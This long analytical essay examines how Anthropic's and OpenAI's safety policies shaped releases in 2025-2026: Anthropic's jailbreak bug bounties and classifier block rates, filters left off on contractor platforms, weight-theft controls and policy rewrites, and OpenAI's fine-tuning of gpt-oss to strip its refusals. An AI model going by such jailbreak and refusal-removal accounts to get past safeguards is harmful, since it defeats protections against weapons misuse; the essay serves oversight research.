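Most of the evidence from human attackers came from tests of older classifiers, including some that Anthropic had trained to block questions about chemical weapons. In a public challenge, Anthropic asked people to get answers to eight such questions. Of the 339 participants who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got answers to all eight. Anthropic estimated that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, with an average of 50. In an earlier study, 405 invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak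 that gave answers about as detailed as an unprotected model's.

The successful jailbreaks also seemed to make the model's answers worse. On seven of the eight questions, the jailbroken answers contained fewer of the expected details than answers from a version of the model without restrictions. Anthropic noted that participants moved on as soon as they reached the pass mark, so a patient attacker could probably have got more detail.

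The classifiers that Anthropic planned to launch went through automated tests. An attack counted as blocked if the classifiers stopped either the question or the model's answer.

| Test material | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| WMDP, a public test of knowledge related to weapons | 64.6% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, a public test of laboratory knowledge | 72.3% |
| Material from Anthropic's own trial of planning a biological attack | 100% |
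| 25 harmful biology questions, disguised with known jailbreak methods | 99.7% |
| Attacks from an earlier bug bounty that had drawn out detailed answers | 98.3% |

The first two figures matter least, even though they look poor. Researchers deliberately left the most dangerous questions out of both public tests, so a good filter should let some of the material through. For comparison with the last row, the earlier system that had withstood thousands of hours of attack blocked 93.1% of the same material.

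The tests gave the engineers good reason to think the new filter was at least as strong as the old one. They could not be sure, because the deployed classifiers were smaller than the ones people had attacked for months, and Anthropic had tuned them to interrupt fewer innocent users. Anthropic expected a highly effective, publicly known jailbreak to be available on at most one day in five to ten. It could call a safeguard with that failure rate ready only because it assumed attackers need help for weeks.

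Running the classifiers took extra computing power. Anthropic called the amount moderate but gave no figure in either report. In the trial on 16,000 prompts, the retrained classifier wrongly blocked 21.5% of a set of graduate-level biology questions, up from 17.9% before retraining. Anthropic said that such mistakes would affect only a narrow range of real traffic, and that training on more harmless biology could probably reduce them.

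### Eleven months with the filter switched off

The tests measured how well the classifiers worked while they were running, but in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that they had not been running everywhere. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the classifiers did not cover the platforms where outside contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when ASL-3 began, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the records that might have revealed the problem.

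Anthropic later had one of its models search all the messages people sent in that period. The model marked 1,197 conversations as high risk, nearly all from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The harm was therefore probably small, but many of the firms that hired the contractors had no screening that would have kept out an attacker. Anthropic concluded that similar unknown problems were now more likely.

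The gap means that the people who approved ASL-3 in May 2025 were wrong about how much of the system it covered. They had published careful evidence about the filter's strength but far less about where it operated. An engineer who noticed the missing coverage might have had good grounds to object to the launch, but there is no sign that anyone did.

### Protecting the weights

Anthropic added more than 100 security controls, many of them common in companies that take security seriously. For example, an employee who wants access to the model weights must log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, so a thief who takes over one account still needs someone else to agree. The permission soon expires. Company computers also run only approved software.

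One control, which Anthropic considered more unusual, limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. The limit works because the weights are very large. If they took up one terabyte, a thief would need about 28 hours to copy them out at 10 megabytes a second, or about 12 days at 1 megabyte a second, which would give security staff time to notice. The limits were preliminary at launch. Anthropic expected them eventually to become low enough to make undetected theft very difficult, so they were not yet that low when the company declared the standard met.

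Anthropic reported that 5.2% of its employees worked on security or in related roles, just inside the 5 to 10% it had forecast for ASL-3. A year earlier, Joseph had put the share at 8%. The two figures may count different jobs, and because the company was growing quickly, the number of security staff could have risen while the share fell. Still, the comparison suggests that Anthropic met its forecast without a last-minute increase in the share of staff working on security.

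### What the policy changed inside Anthropic

Karnofsky gave the most detailed inside account of what the policy achieved. He believes that Anthropic would not have reached its level of jailbreak resistance without this policy or one very much like it. He thinks researchers prioritised the classifiers largely because of pressure from the policy. It acted as a forcing function, a public goal or rule that makes an organisation finish work it would otherwise put off.

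Putting the classifiers into use took work from several groups. One had to fit them into the systems that serve customers, and others had to keep those systems fast and cheap to run. Someone had to handle complaints about wrongly blocked questions, decide who received exemptions, and persuade partner companies to run the same filters. These people had different managers and priorities, and some disagreed about what was dangerous. Because the leadership had publicly adopted the goal, nobody could easily dismiss it as another team's project. The Responsible Scaling Officer tracked decisions across the company that might weaken the protections and met regularly with the departments involved.

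According to Karnofsky, writing the public safeguards report also helped because it forced staff to collect the evidence in one place and see where it was weakest. When colleagues later proposed changes to the filters or exemptions, people often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next report.

Karnofsky helped invent this kind of policy in 2023, which gives him a reason to credit it. But he was writing to justify replacing much of it, and he said he was unsure whether jailbreak resistance had been worth all the effort. His main claim also has some outside support. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research who was criticising Anthropic at the time, thought OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely as Opus 4 to have crossed the threshold, and had much worse protections. If he was right, competition alone was not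 producing safeguards this strong in spring 2025.

Karnofsky was less positive about security. The policy led Anthropic to hire and organise more security staff, which he thought was good. But it also concentrated their attention on theft of the weights, and especially on the outbound data limits, perhaps drawing it away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company more generally. Staff also disagreed about what ASL-3 required. Some believed it meant stopping even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considered unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thought Anthropic probably met even without the data limits.

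### The change to the insider requirement

On 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch, Anthropic changed which insiders its security requirement excluded, calling the change a "minor revision" to a footnote. The old text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new text excluded all "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defined as anyone who has continuing access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process model weights.

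The day after the launch, Greenblatt objected that Anthropic had not explained which systems it meant or how many people could get access. He suspected that the exclusion covered a large share of the technical staff, and doubted that, if so, the company could still be highly protected against organised criminals, who often break in by taking over an employee's account. He also thought the old requirement had been easier for staff to check, since any engineer could ask how hard it would be for them to steal the weights.

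As Greenblatt summarised it, Anthropic justified the change by arguing that theft adds little to the risk from amateur weapon makers. He replied that other people might steal the model for other reasons and then spread it. ASL-3 also applied to models that could do the work of a junior AI researcher, and it would have to protect increasingly capable models until the next standard took over. Greenblatt had some sympathy for the change as it applied to amateur weapons, but very little when it came to AI research.

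His other worry was about the timing. If the security work had already met the old requirement, Anthropic had no obvious need to change it, so perhaps the work had not been good enough and the company was briefly breaking its own policy. He accepted that there were innocent explanations:

- Anthropic may have met the old requirement with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep.
- A late review may have found a weakness, which staff covered with temporary measures until the text changed.
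- The company may have decided that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 only after the change, though that would mean it decided in the last eight days.

Anthropic has not published enough to show which of these is right, if any. Karnofsky's account makes the suspicion somewhat more plausible, because he confirms that some staff understood the requirement in the stricter sense and that Anthropic could not realistically have met that version in time. His account is also consistent with a more ordinary explanation, that Anthropic noticed its employees disagreed about a footnote and settled the matter before the footnote applied to anything. The old text is evidence against this explanation, because it named only one narrow exclusion, which made the stricter reading more natural.

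Anthropic followed its procedure for changes. According to the commentary *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a rule from October 2024 required the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to propose any change and the Board to approve it. The company also had to publish the new text before it took effect and record the differences. But the same two officials who proposed changes also decided whether a model met the standard, and the rule gave outsiders no time to comment.

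One reader told Greenblatt that a company may understand a risk better as the decision approaches and reasonably conclude that a lower standard is enough. Greenblatt agreed that this could happen, but thought a company should avoid weakening a policy just as it starts to apply, because outsiders then have no time to respond. He complained that the public had to trust Anthropic about whether it had kept its word. He did not think slightly weaker security for Opus 4 was a great danger in itself.

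If the security work did fall short of the old requirement, the revision removed the engineers' strongest ground for objecting. Before 14 May, someone who thought colleagues could steal the weights too easily could have argued that a condition of release was unmet. After the revision, the standard no longer covered that concern, so the company needed no waiver, as with GPT-5.3-Codex.

### The promise to define ASL-4

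In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to defining ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. On the day Claude Opus 4 launched, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argued that the company had broken this promise, because the policy then in force did not define ASL-4.

An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the 2023 text was outdated and that the company had changed how the levels worked in October 2024. After publication, the company added that its policy did contain the ability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also included "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model was approaching those thresholds, and that these were still missing. Anthropic did not note that it had removed the promise in the main list of policy versions on its website, but it did show the change in a marked-up document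 linked from the same page.

Both sides are partly right. Anthropic had published part of what it originally promised, and a determined reader could find that it had dropped the rest. The change also came seven months before the launch, so it looks much less like a response to one particular item being late than the insider footnote does. But it did remove a possible cause of delay. In the 2024 interview with Joseph, the host, Rob Wiblin, understood the promise to mean that Anthropic would have to pause training of a model about to reach ASL-3 if it had not finished defining ASL-4, and Joseph did not correct him. Joseph did say that such definitions were very hard to write in advance, which may be why the company stopped promising them.

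### Whether the launch waited

No public evidence shows that ASL-3 delayed Opus 4. Anthropic is not known to have missed an announced date, and no employee has described the launch as waiting for the classifiers or the security controls. Anthropic was still finalising the measures when Kaplan spoke to Perrigo earlier in May, so the work ended within a few weeks of the release. "We really don't want to impact customers," Kaplan said, adding that the company was trying to be prepared. Executives may have set the date around the engineers' estimates, but nothing published confirms this.

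Early preparation may have brought the launch forward. To release Opus 4 under the old protections, Anthropic would have needed to show that the model was safely below the ASL-3 threshold, and its staff were still working on that question on launch day. With ASL-3 safeguards in place, the company only had to rule out the need for ASL-4, so it could release the model before settling whether it needed ASL-3.

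Having the safeguards ready also made it easier for the capability testers to be honest. If the classifiers had been six months from completion, a tester who said "we can't rule it out" would have been stopping the launch, and colleagues would have had a strong reason to argue. In May 2025 the same judgement instead meant using some computing power and annoying some biologists. Karnofsky later described heavy pressure over the higher levels, where the protections could not be ready.

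By finishing the safeguards on time, engineers lost most of their power to delay Opus 4. The prospect of a delay had already helped them get researchers' time, a place for the classifiers in the product, and cooperation from departments with other priorities. That prospect helps only while executives believe an unfinished safeguard would stop a launch. If a company can revise a requirement eight days before a launch, its executives have less reason to believe this, and its engineers have a weaker argument the next time they ask for help early.

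## OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025: more testing before an irreversible release

In March 2025, OpenAI announced that it would release an open-weight language model, its first since GPT-2 in 2019. Anyone can download the weights of such a model and run it on their own machine, where OpenAI could not enforce a filter. Anthropic, by contrast, could filter requests to Claude Opus 4 because they passed through computers that Anthropic or a partner company controlled. OpenAI postponed the release in June and again in July, the second time saying it needed more safety tests.

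### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A company that runs a model itself can ban an abusive user, repair a classifier or withdraw the model. OpenAI acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that once the weights are public, it cannot add protections or revoke access. Releasing a corrected version would not solve the problem because, as BGR pointed out in *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*, an attacker could install the flawed version, and no automatic update would replace it.

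Anyone who runs the model can also leave out any filter supplied with it, or fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular purpose). In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) cut the model's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero by fine-tuning it, without making it worse at a general science test.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is harder to undo, because the model never learns it. OpenAI filtered out some hazardous biological text and roughly halved several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without the same reduction. The two did about equally well on biology, so halving the data made little difference.

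OpenAI therefore had to find out whether the model would still be too weak to be very dangerous after an attacker removed its refusals, since finishing a filter could not make it ready. Suppose three more weeks of testing would reveal a dangerous ability. If a company launched a hosted model without those tests, it would expose the public for three weeks but could then restrict the model. If it had published the weights, everyone who had downloaded them would keep the dangerous model.

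### Two postponements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the model on 31 March and promised "extra work" on safety because people would modify the model after its release. Johannes Heidecke, who worked on safety at OpenAI, said the company was particularly focused on harmful fine-tuning and would test for it with outside experts, according to *OpenAI is planning on launching its first open-weight model in years* (Tom's Guide).

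OpenAI first planned to release the model by the end of June, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer*. On 10 June, Altman moved the release to later in the summer. He said the research team had done something "unexpected and quite amazing" that needed more time, and did not mention safety.

By 10 July, news outlets expected the launch the following week. On 11 July, Altman confirmed that this had been the plan but said OpenAI was delaying the release to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas". He wrote that the company did not know how long this would take, and explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, called the model phenomenal but said the standard for an open release was high because "this one can't be deprecated", meaning that OpenAI could not retire it (The Decoder's *OpenAI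 delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025)).

OpenAI released the model in two sizes, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August, about three weeks after the planned date. It published the study by Wallace and colleagues the same day.

### Making the model as dangerous as possible

Wallace and colleagues wanted to estimate the most harm that a capable attacker could do with gpt-oss-120b, the larger model. They imagined someone with technical skill and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate that attacker, they used OpenAI's best training methods to make one version as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. OpenAI kept both versions private. The researchers left out AI self-improvement because they thought the model was far from the High threshold in that area and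 that a little more training would not be enough to reach it.

To judge how dangerous the two versions were, the researchers compared them with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. They also tested three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, to find out how much the release would add to what attackers could already download. The biology version did best on questions it could answer from text and worst at working out why a laboratory procedure had failed.

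| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with the Chinese models | Compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions about the stages of a biological attack | Lower | About the same | Higher |
| Obscure practical knowledge | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 | Above most individuals, below their consensus |
| ProtocolQA: errors in published procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 | Lower |
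| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished procedures | Lower | Higher than all three | Lower |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, supplied four more tests. On average, the biology version scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek R1.

The hacking version improved little. It scored three points below o3 on professional-level hacking puzzles, and neither model could complete any of five simulated network attacks unaided. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals did not help. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need about 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching downloaded code for flaws, but making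 them on a live system would risk discovery.

The researchers did not fine-tune the Chinese models, so attackers could probably get more out of them than the scores indicate. That supports OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss added only a little to the existing risk. The study is weaker evidence that the model was safe in absolute terms. The researchers acknowledged that an attacker with more data or better supporting software might do better than they did. And although o3 was below High, it was close, having beaten the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA. Gpt-oss was slightly weaker, but nobody can monitor its use, so it was not obviously safer than o3 behind OpenAI's protections.

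### What the outside reviewers could change

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to criticise the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked as urgent. It trained the biology version harder on finding laboratory errors, replaced an outdated virology test and added TroubleshootingBench, whose procedures are not available online. These changes gave OpenAI a better chance of finding out if the model was dangerous.

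The reviewers' task was narrow. According to METR (2025), OpenAI would consider only advice it could carry out in 14 business days, and it did not ask the reviewers whether releasing the weights was a good idea. The first draft METR saw covered fine-tuning of o4-mini, and OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b after receiving the advice. An earlier version of OpenAI's guidelines had also invited advice on protections, but the final version covered only tests and ways to draw out dangerous abilities.

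One reviewer recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria for a High rating because it covered real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying it measured something the other tests did not. Since no model had reached the expert baseline on ProtocolQA, keeping it as a requirement made a High rating harder to reach. The new test's results also weighed against a High rating, so the conclusion did not rest on ProtocolQA alone.

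METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for a High rating. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or explain how it had recorded them. METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed from its discussion of these criteria a reference to differences between the draft and the published study. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI moved a threshold, though the deletion does not show that it did.

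### How the results entered the decision

The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the fine-tuning tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity, even after OpenAI tried to make it dangerous. Wallace and colleagues wrote that their results contributed to the decision to release the model, and OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) also said the results informed that decision. The researchers presented their study as one input to the final judgement of risk, which also depended on threat models and available safeguards.

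A High rating would have been much harder to handle than it was for GPT-5.3-Codex, because OpenAI could not have relied on classifiers and account monitoring. If executives had kept to the framework, that rating would probably have stopped the release or forced OpenAI to publish a weaker model. Heidecke had said in March that the company would not release a model it believed posed catastrophic risks, but the results never required OpenAI to withhold the model.

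Outside experts mostly approved of the process. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected their reactions in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, praised the fine-tuning and OpenAI's openness about which advice it had rejected. He added that OpenAI had once promised such rigorous testing for all its frontier models, failed to do it and then quietly dropped the promise. Ryan Greenblatt, who criticized Anthropic's insider footnote, saw about a 25% chance that people would later conclude gpt-oss-120b had High capability, but thought releasing it made the world safer on balance.

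### Kimi K2 and other explanations for the July delay

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 on 11 July, the day Altman announced the second postponement. Gizmodo reported speculation that OpenAI feared being outshone, though nobody at the company had confirmed it. On 30 July, the software developer Simon Willison wondered whether OpenAI wanted its model to be notably better than the new Chinese ones (Willison, 2025).

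Competition influenced the project. In January, after the success of DeepSeek's open models, Altman admitted that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing models openly. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, described the August launch as clearly a response to open-source rivals. She noted that OpenAI declined to publish performance comparisons with Chinese models, even though its safety researchers had made such comparisons on biology.

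Those facts show why OpenAI wanted to release an open model, but they do not explain the delay well. Kimi K2 had nearly a trillion parameters, while gpt-oss-120b had about 117 billion, few enough to run on a single high-end chip. OpenAI could therefore have promoted its model as the best of its size whatever Moonshot did. Executives would have had only hours to assess Kimi K2 before Altman's post, unless they knew about it in advance. The delay also gave other Chinese companies time to release more models.

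Yuchen Jin, an AI entrepreneur, rejected the Kimi explanation and wrote that OpenAI had "realized a big issue just before release". Jin did not name a source or describe the issue, which could have concerned safety. Gizmodo raised the possibility that OpenAI would retrain the model. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours, or about 17 days on 5,000 chips, so the delay was just long enough to retrain it. But SecureBio had finished its tests before Kimi K2 came out, and OpenAI later published the results as evidence about gpt-oss. It would have had little reason to do so if it had rebuilt the model after those tests.

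The safety explanation has better support. Altman and Heidecke had described the necessary tests in March, more than three months before OpenAI would have needed an excuse. OpenAI publicly abandoned a launch date. Altman had announced a delay in June without mentioning safety, so he did not need a safety reason in July. OpenAI also did some of the testing during the delay, since it compared gpt-oss with Kimi K2 and could not have done so before Moonshot released that model.

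OpenAI faced the same question about a hosted product, ChatGPT agent, which it treated as having High capability in biology. It released the agent on 17 July, in the week it had planned to publish the open model. Wallace and colleagues gave the agent's High designation as a reason to examine gpt-oss's biological abilities especially carefully.

None of this identifies the test that was unfinished on 11 July. METR does not date the review, so the 14 business days allowed for the reviewers' advice may have ended before the planned launch. They could also have fallen within the delay, ending on 31 July if they began on 14 July. It is also not known whether engineers asked for the delay, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee demanded it, or Altman decided on it himself. Unfinished testing probably delayed the release, but there is no direct evidence that engineers had to change an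 executive's mind.

### What OpenAI gained by waiting

OpenAI has not described any change to the model during the July delay. The report of 10 July had predicted a model about as capable as o3-mini, but gpt-oss-120b came close to the stronger o4-mini. OpenAI may have improved the model late, or the report may have described the smaller gpt-oss-20b, which matched the prediction. After the delay, OpenAI still published both models under a licence that lets almost anyone use and modify them.

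The evidence changed more. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned version generally did better than R1. If OpenAI had launched in mid-July, it would have released a model that an attacker could probably make more capable in biology than the strongest open model it had tested. OpenAI then added Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not significantly advance what was already available. Kimi K2 may have been unrelated to the delay, but it made the release easier to defend.

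That argument can justify a long series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last. Mowshowitz worried about this gradual escalation, and Wallace and colleagues warned that developers must also consider absolute risk, or small increases could eventually bring open models to High or Critical levels. The baseline for comparison has already risen considerably. In July 2026, Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, which reached frontier-level results, and planned to publish its weights later that month (Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026)). OpenAI still offers its most capable models only through services it controls, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

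## Anthropic's 2026 policy change: safeguards that could not be ready in time

Anthropic's engineers finished the ASL-3 protections in time for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI finished testing gpt-oss about three weeks late. Anthropic's policy also had higher levels, whose protections might take years to build. On 24 February 2026, before it judged that any model had reached those levels, Anthropic replaced the policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Under the new policy, the company no longer promised to hold a model back until such protections were ready.

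### What the higher levels demanded

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contained two thresholds that required more than ASL-3 safeguards. A model would cross CBRN-4 if it could substantially help a moderately resourced government weapons programme, for instance by making a team of newly qualified biologists nearly as capable as a world-class state laboratory. It would cross AI R&D-5 if it sped up AI development enough for the field to make two years of normal progress in one. Anthropic measured progress in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. It estimated that this normally grew about 35-fold a year, so two years' growth would be 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold.

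For AI R&D-5, Anthropic required at least ASL-4 security, which would protect the model weights from thieves working for governments. It expected to require both ASL-4 security and ASL-4 protections against misuse for CBRN-4, but it never defined either standard in detail.

The policy's explicit rule about pausing training covered only ASL-3 security. But Anthropic had also made a general commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Together with the ASL-4 requirement, that commitment implied that the company would have to stop at the higher thresholds if it could not keep out state-backed thieves. Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, confirmed that people generally understood it that way.

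### Why Anthropic thought it could not comply

In 2025 Anthropic called its required safeguards achievable with enough investment and planning. By February 2026, it thought a single company might be unable to achieve the strongest ones. It cited a report by RAND, an American research organisation, on protecting model weights. RAND's top security level, SL5, is meant to stop the world's most capable hacking organisations even when a theft is their top priority. RAND judged this level "currently not possible" and said reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies.

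RAND's judgement does not show that ASL-4 was impossible, because Anthropic never equated ASL-4 with SL5. For models that automate AI research, Anthropic now recommends security roughly in line with SL4, one level below SL5. However, it had warned that AI R&D-5 might need more than ASL-4.

Karnofsky's argument about time bears more directly on the decision. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the weights from governments that soon unless the company paused development, potentially for years, or put security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar. The second option could mean, for example, releasing models only in very limited settings.

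Anthropic had hoped not to face this problem alone, because a model that reached a threshold would alert governments to the danger. Its tests proved too ambiguous for that, as they had for Claude Opus 4, and more powerful models were available by the time longer laboratory studies ended. Meanwhile, governments prioritized competitiveness and growth. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 loosely enough to meet it easily, but decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

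### Pressure on the people who assessed risk

Teams preparing for ASL-3 had a long but finite list of work. Karnofsky found that preparations for ASL-4 had none of that urgency. Staff could gamble on ambitious projects that would probably waste a lot of effort, or improve security gradually and hope the requirements would not apply soon.

Karnofsky also described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities or that protections were on track to be strong enough. If assessors had found that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down alone. He thought this could do the company extreme damage with little benefit to the public. He did not believe Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls, but he had felt the pressure and wanted to remove it.

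Karnofsky had been pushing for a new policy since February 2025, so he had a reason to stress the old one's faults. But his admission that commercial consequences weighed on safety assessments is unflattering to Anthropic, his employer, which makes this part of his account more credible.

Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a lower threshold, AI R&D-4, defined as the ability to do all the work of a junior researcher. It acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work, similar to what the policy required above that threshold. This supports Karnofsky's view that the calls were reasonable, because the doubtful finding saved the company little work. At AI R&D-5, the same kind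 of finding could have let the company avoid a pause of several years, and a report could not have made up for missing security.

### Ambitious but achievable targets

Karnofsky concluded that a forcing function works best when its target is ambitious but achievable. Resistance to jailbreaks met both conditions. ASL-3 security was either ambitious or achievable, depending on how staff read the requirement, but not both. The ASL-4 goals were not close to achievable. He blamed the way he and others had chosen the targets. They had worked out what would make the risk low without asking what staff could do in the time available.

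A safeguard target has little effect when it is too distant. Suppose a model is ready in week 10 and its security will be ready in week 15. If the engineers save two weeks, the company can launch two weeks sooner, so executives have a reason to give them more staff. But if the security won't be ready until week 150, saving two weeks only moves the launch to week 148. Executives who are unwilling to wait more than two years gain nothing from that, and they will look for a way to change the rule.

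The problem with setting targets this way is that a stolen model is just as dangerous, however hard it was to protect. Karnofsky's answer was that the company would still publish what it thought would make AI safe, but would no longer use that as its own work plan.

### What Anthropic removed and added

*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps this separation. Anthropic's own plan retains ASL-3 as a minimum, including classifiers at least as robust as the first ones. For models that automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even leading governments could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, but it does not commit to meeting that standard unilaterally.

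Anthropic kept two promises to delay, and both depend on its competitors:

- If it has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

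Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when executives would feel the most pressure to launch. Anthropic also expects that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

Anthropic now publishes its goals for security, alignment, misuse protections and policy in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The goals are not binding, and missing one does not stop a launch. Anthropic grades its own progress and has promised to try not to weaken a goal simply because it cannot reach it.

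Every three to six months, Anthropic also publishes a risk report on its public models and on any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. The report must explain whether the benefits justify the risks and how the company's protections compare with its recommendations for the industry. Staff now estimate how much risk remains, whereas the old policy required them to argue that a safeguard met a standard. Some of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, are that a particular failure is "somewhat unlikely". Because no conclusion automatically stops a launch, assessors can be franker, but a worrying conclusion also gives them less power over the decision.

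The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision, with one exception. If Anthropic concludes that AI poses a high risk across the industry but justifies going ahead largely because its own models add little to that risk, both the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. Under the old policy, the company only had to show them its decision before a launch.

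Outside experts must review a risk report if it covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they see nearly all of the report. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. But Anthropic can send them the report up to a week after it goes to the Board and the Trust, so the review may come too late to affect a decision. Karnofsky said the requirement should ideally have started at a somewhat lower threshold, and that the company had not had time to refine it.

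### Amendments and grades

Anthropic amended the new policy four times between April and July 2026. In April it clarified that it could still pause in situations the policy did not cover. It also gave the Trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. In May it revised the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons.

The AI research threshold was especially hard to define. In April, Anthropic explained that AI must double the rate of AI progress to cross it, which is different from doubling researchers' productivity. If models would normally improve ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). In July, Anthropic added that the threshold is not crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI's help. It excluded these cases because it wanted to detect a runaway acceleration.

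The July version also guarantees fewer employees access to complete risk reports. All staff with regular clearance used to be entitled to read them, but Anthropic now has to show them to at least 200 people and can give the rest a lightly edited version. Anthropic said some of the information was too sensitive to share more widely as the company grew. As a result, fewer engineers can notice if a report describes their work wrongly.

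By April, Anthropic had marked two roadmap goals as achieved. It had launched several "moonshot" security research projects and finished an internal report on how different data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Both goals were easy to grade, but meeting them does not by itself protect a model.

Another goal was a better test of Karnofsky's theory. Anthropic wanted an internal method of finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounties. It set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and had only moderate confidence of meeting it. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met the goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. The target was specific and measurable, but Anthropic chose the test and graded the result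 itself, so outsiders have to trust its judgement that the goal was hard enough.

In October, the company broadened the roadmap beyond its own safeguards, adding a plan to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

### Whether the old policy was ever a gate

Critics of the rewrite argue that if a company can remove a release gate when it is about to matter, it never had one. Anthropic had described the old policy as a public commitment, and its employees, including Nick Joseph in his 2024 interview, had presented that commitment as firm. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

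Some employees may have relied on that impression. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits had joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. Anyone who joined because of the commitment to pause has a reasonable complaint, even if the new policy is better.

Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, including when other developers did not follow similar rules. That is true, but Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall risk from AI if it had used the 2025 policy's exception for careless competitors. Rewriting the policy first removed that requirement.

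Karnofsky had considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic needed to use this exception, and did not think that would obviously have been wrong. He decided against it partly because staff would have had to work from two incompatible plans. He also feared that backing out at the last moment would teach other companies to drop promises as soon as they became inconvenient.

The timing gives each side some support. Karnofsky began pushing for the change before Claude Opus 4 launched, so it was not a sudden response to one late safeguard. But on 10 November 2026, less than nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its AI research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. Anthropic did not think that its newest released model, Claude Mythos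 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The threshold's definition had changed since 2025, but the old one also counted projected progress. So by November, the old policy might well have required Anthropic to have protection against theft by governments, or to pause.

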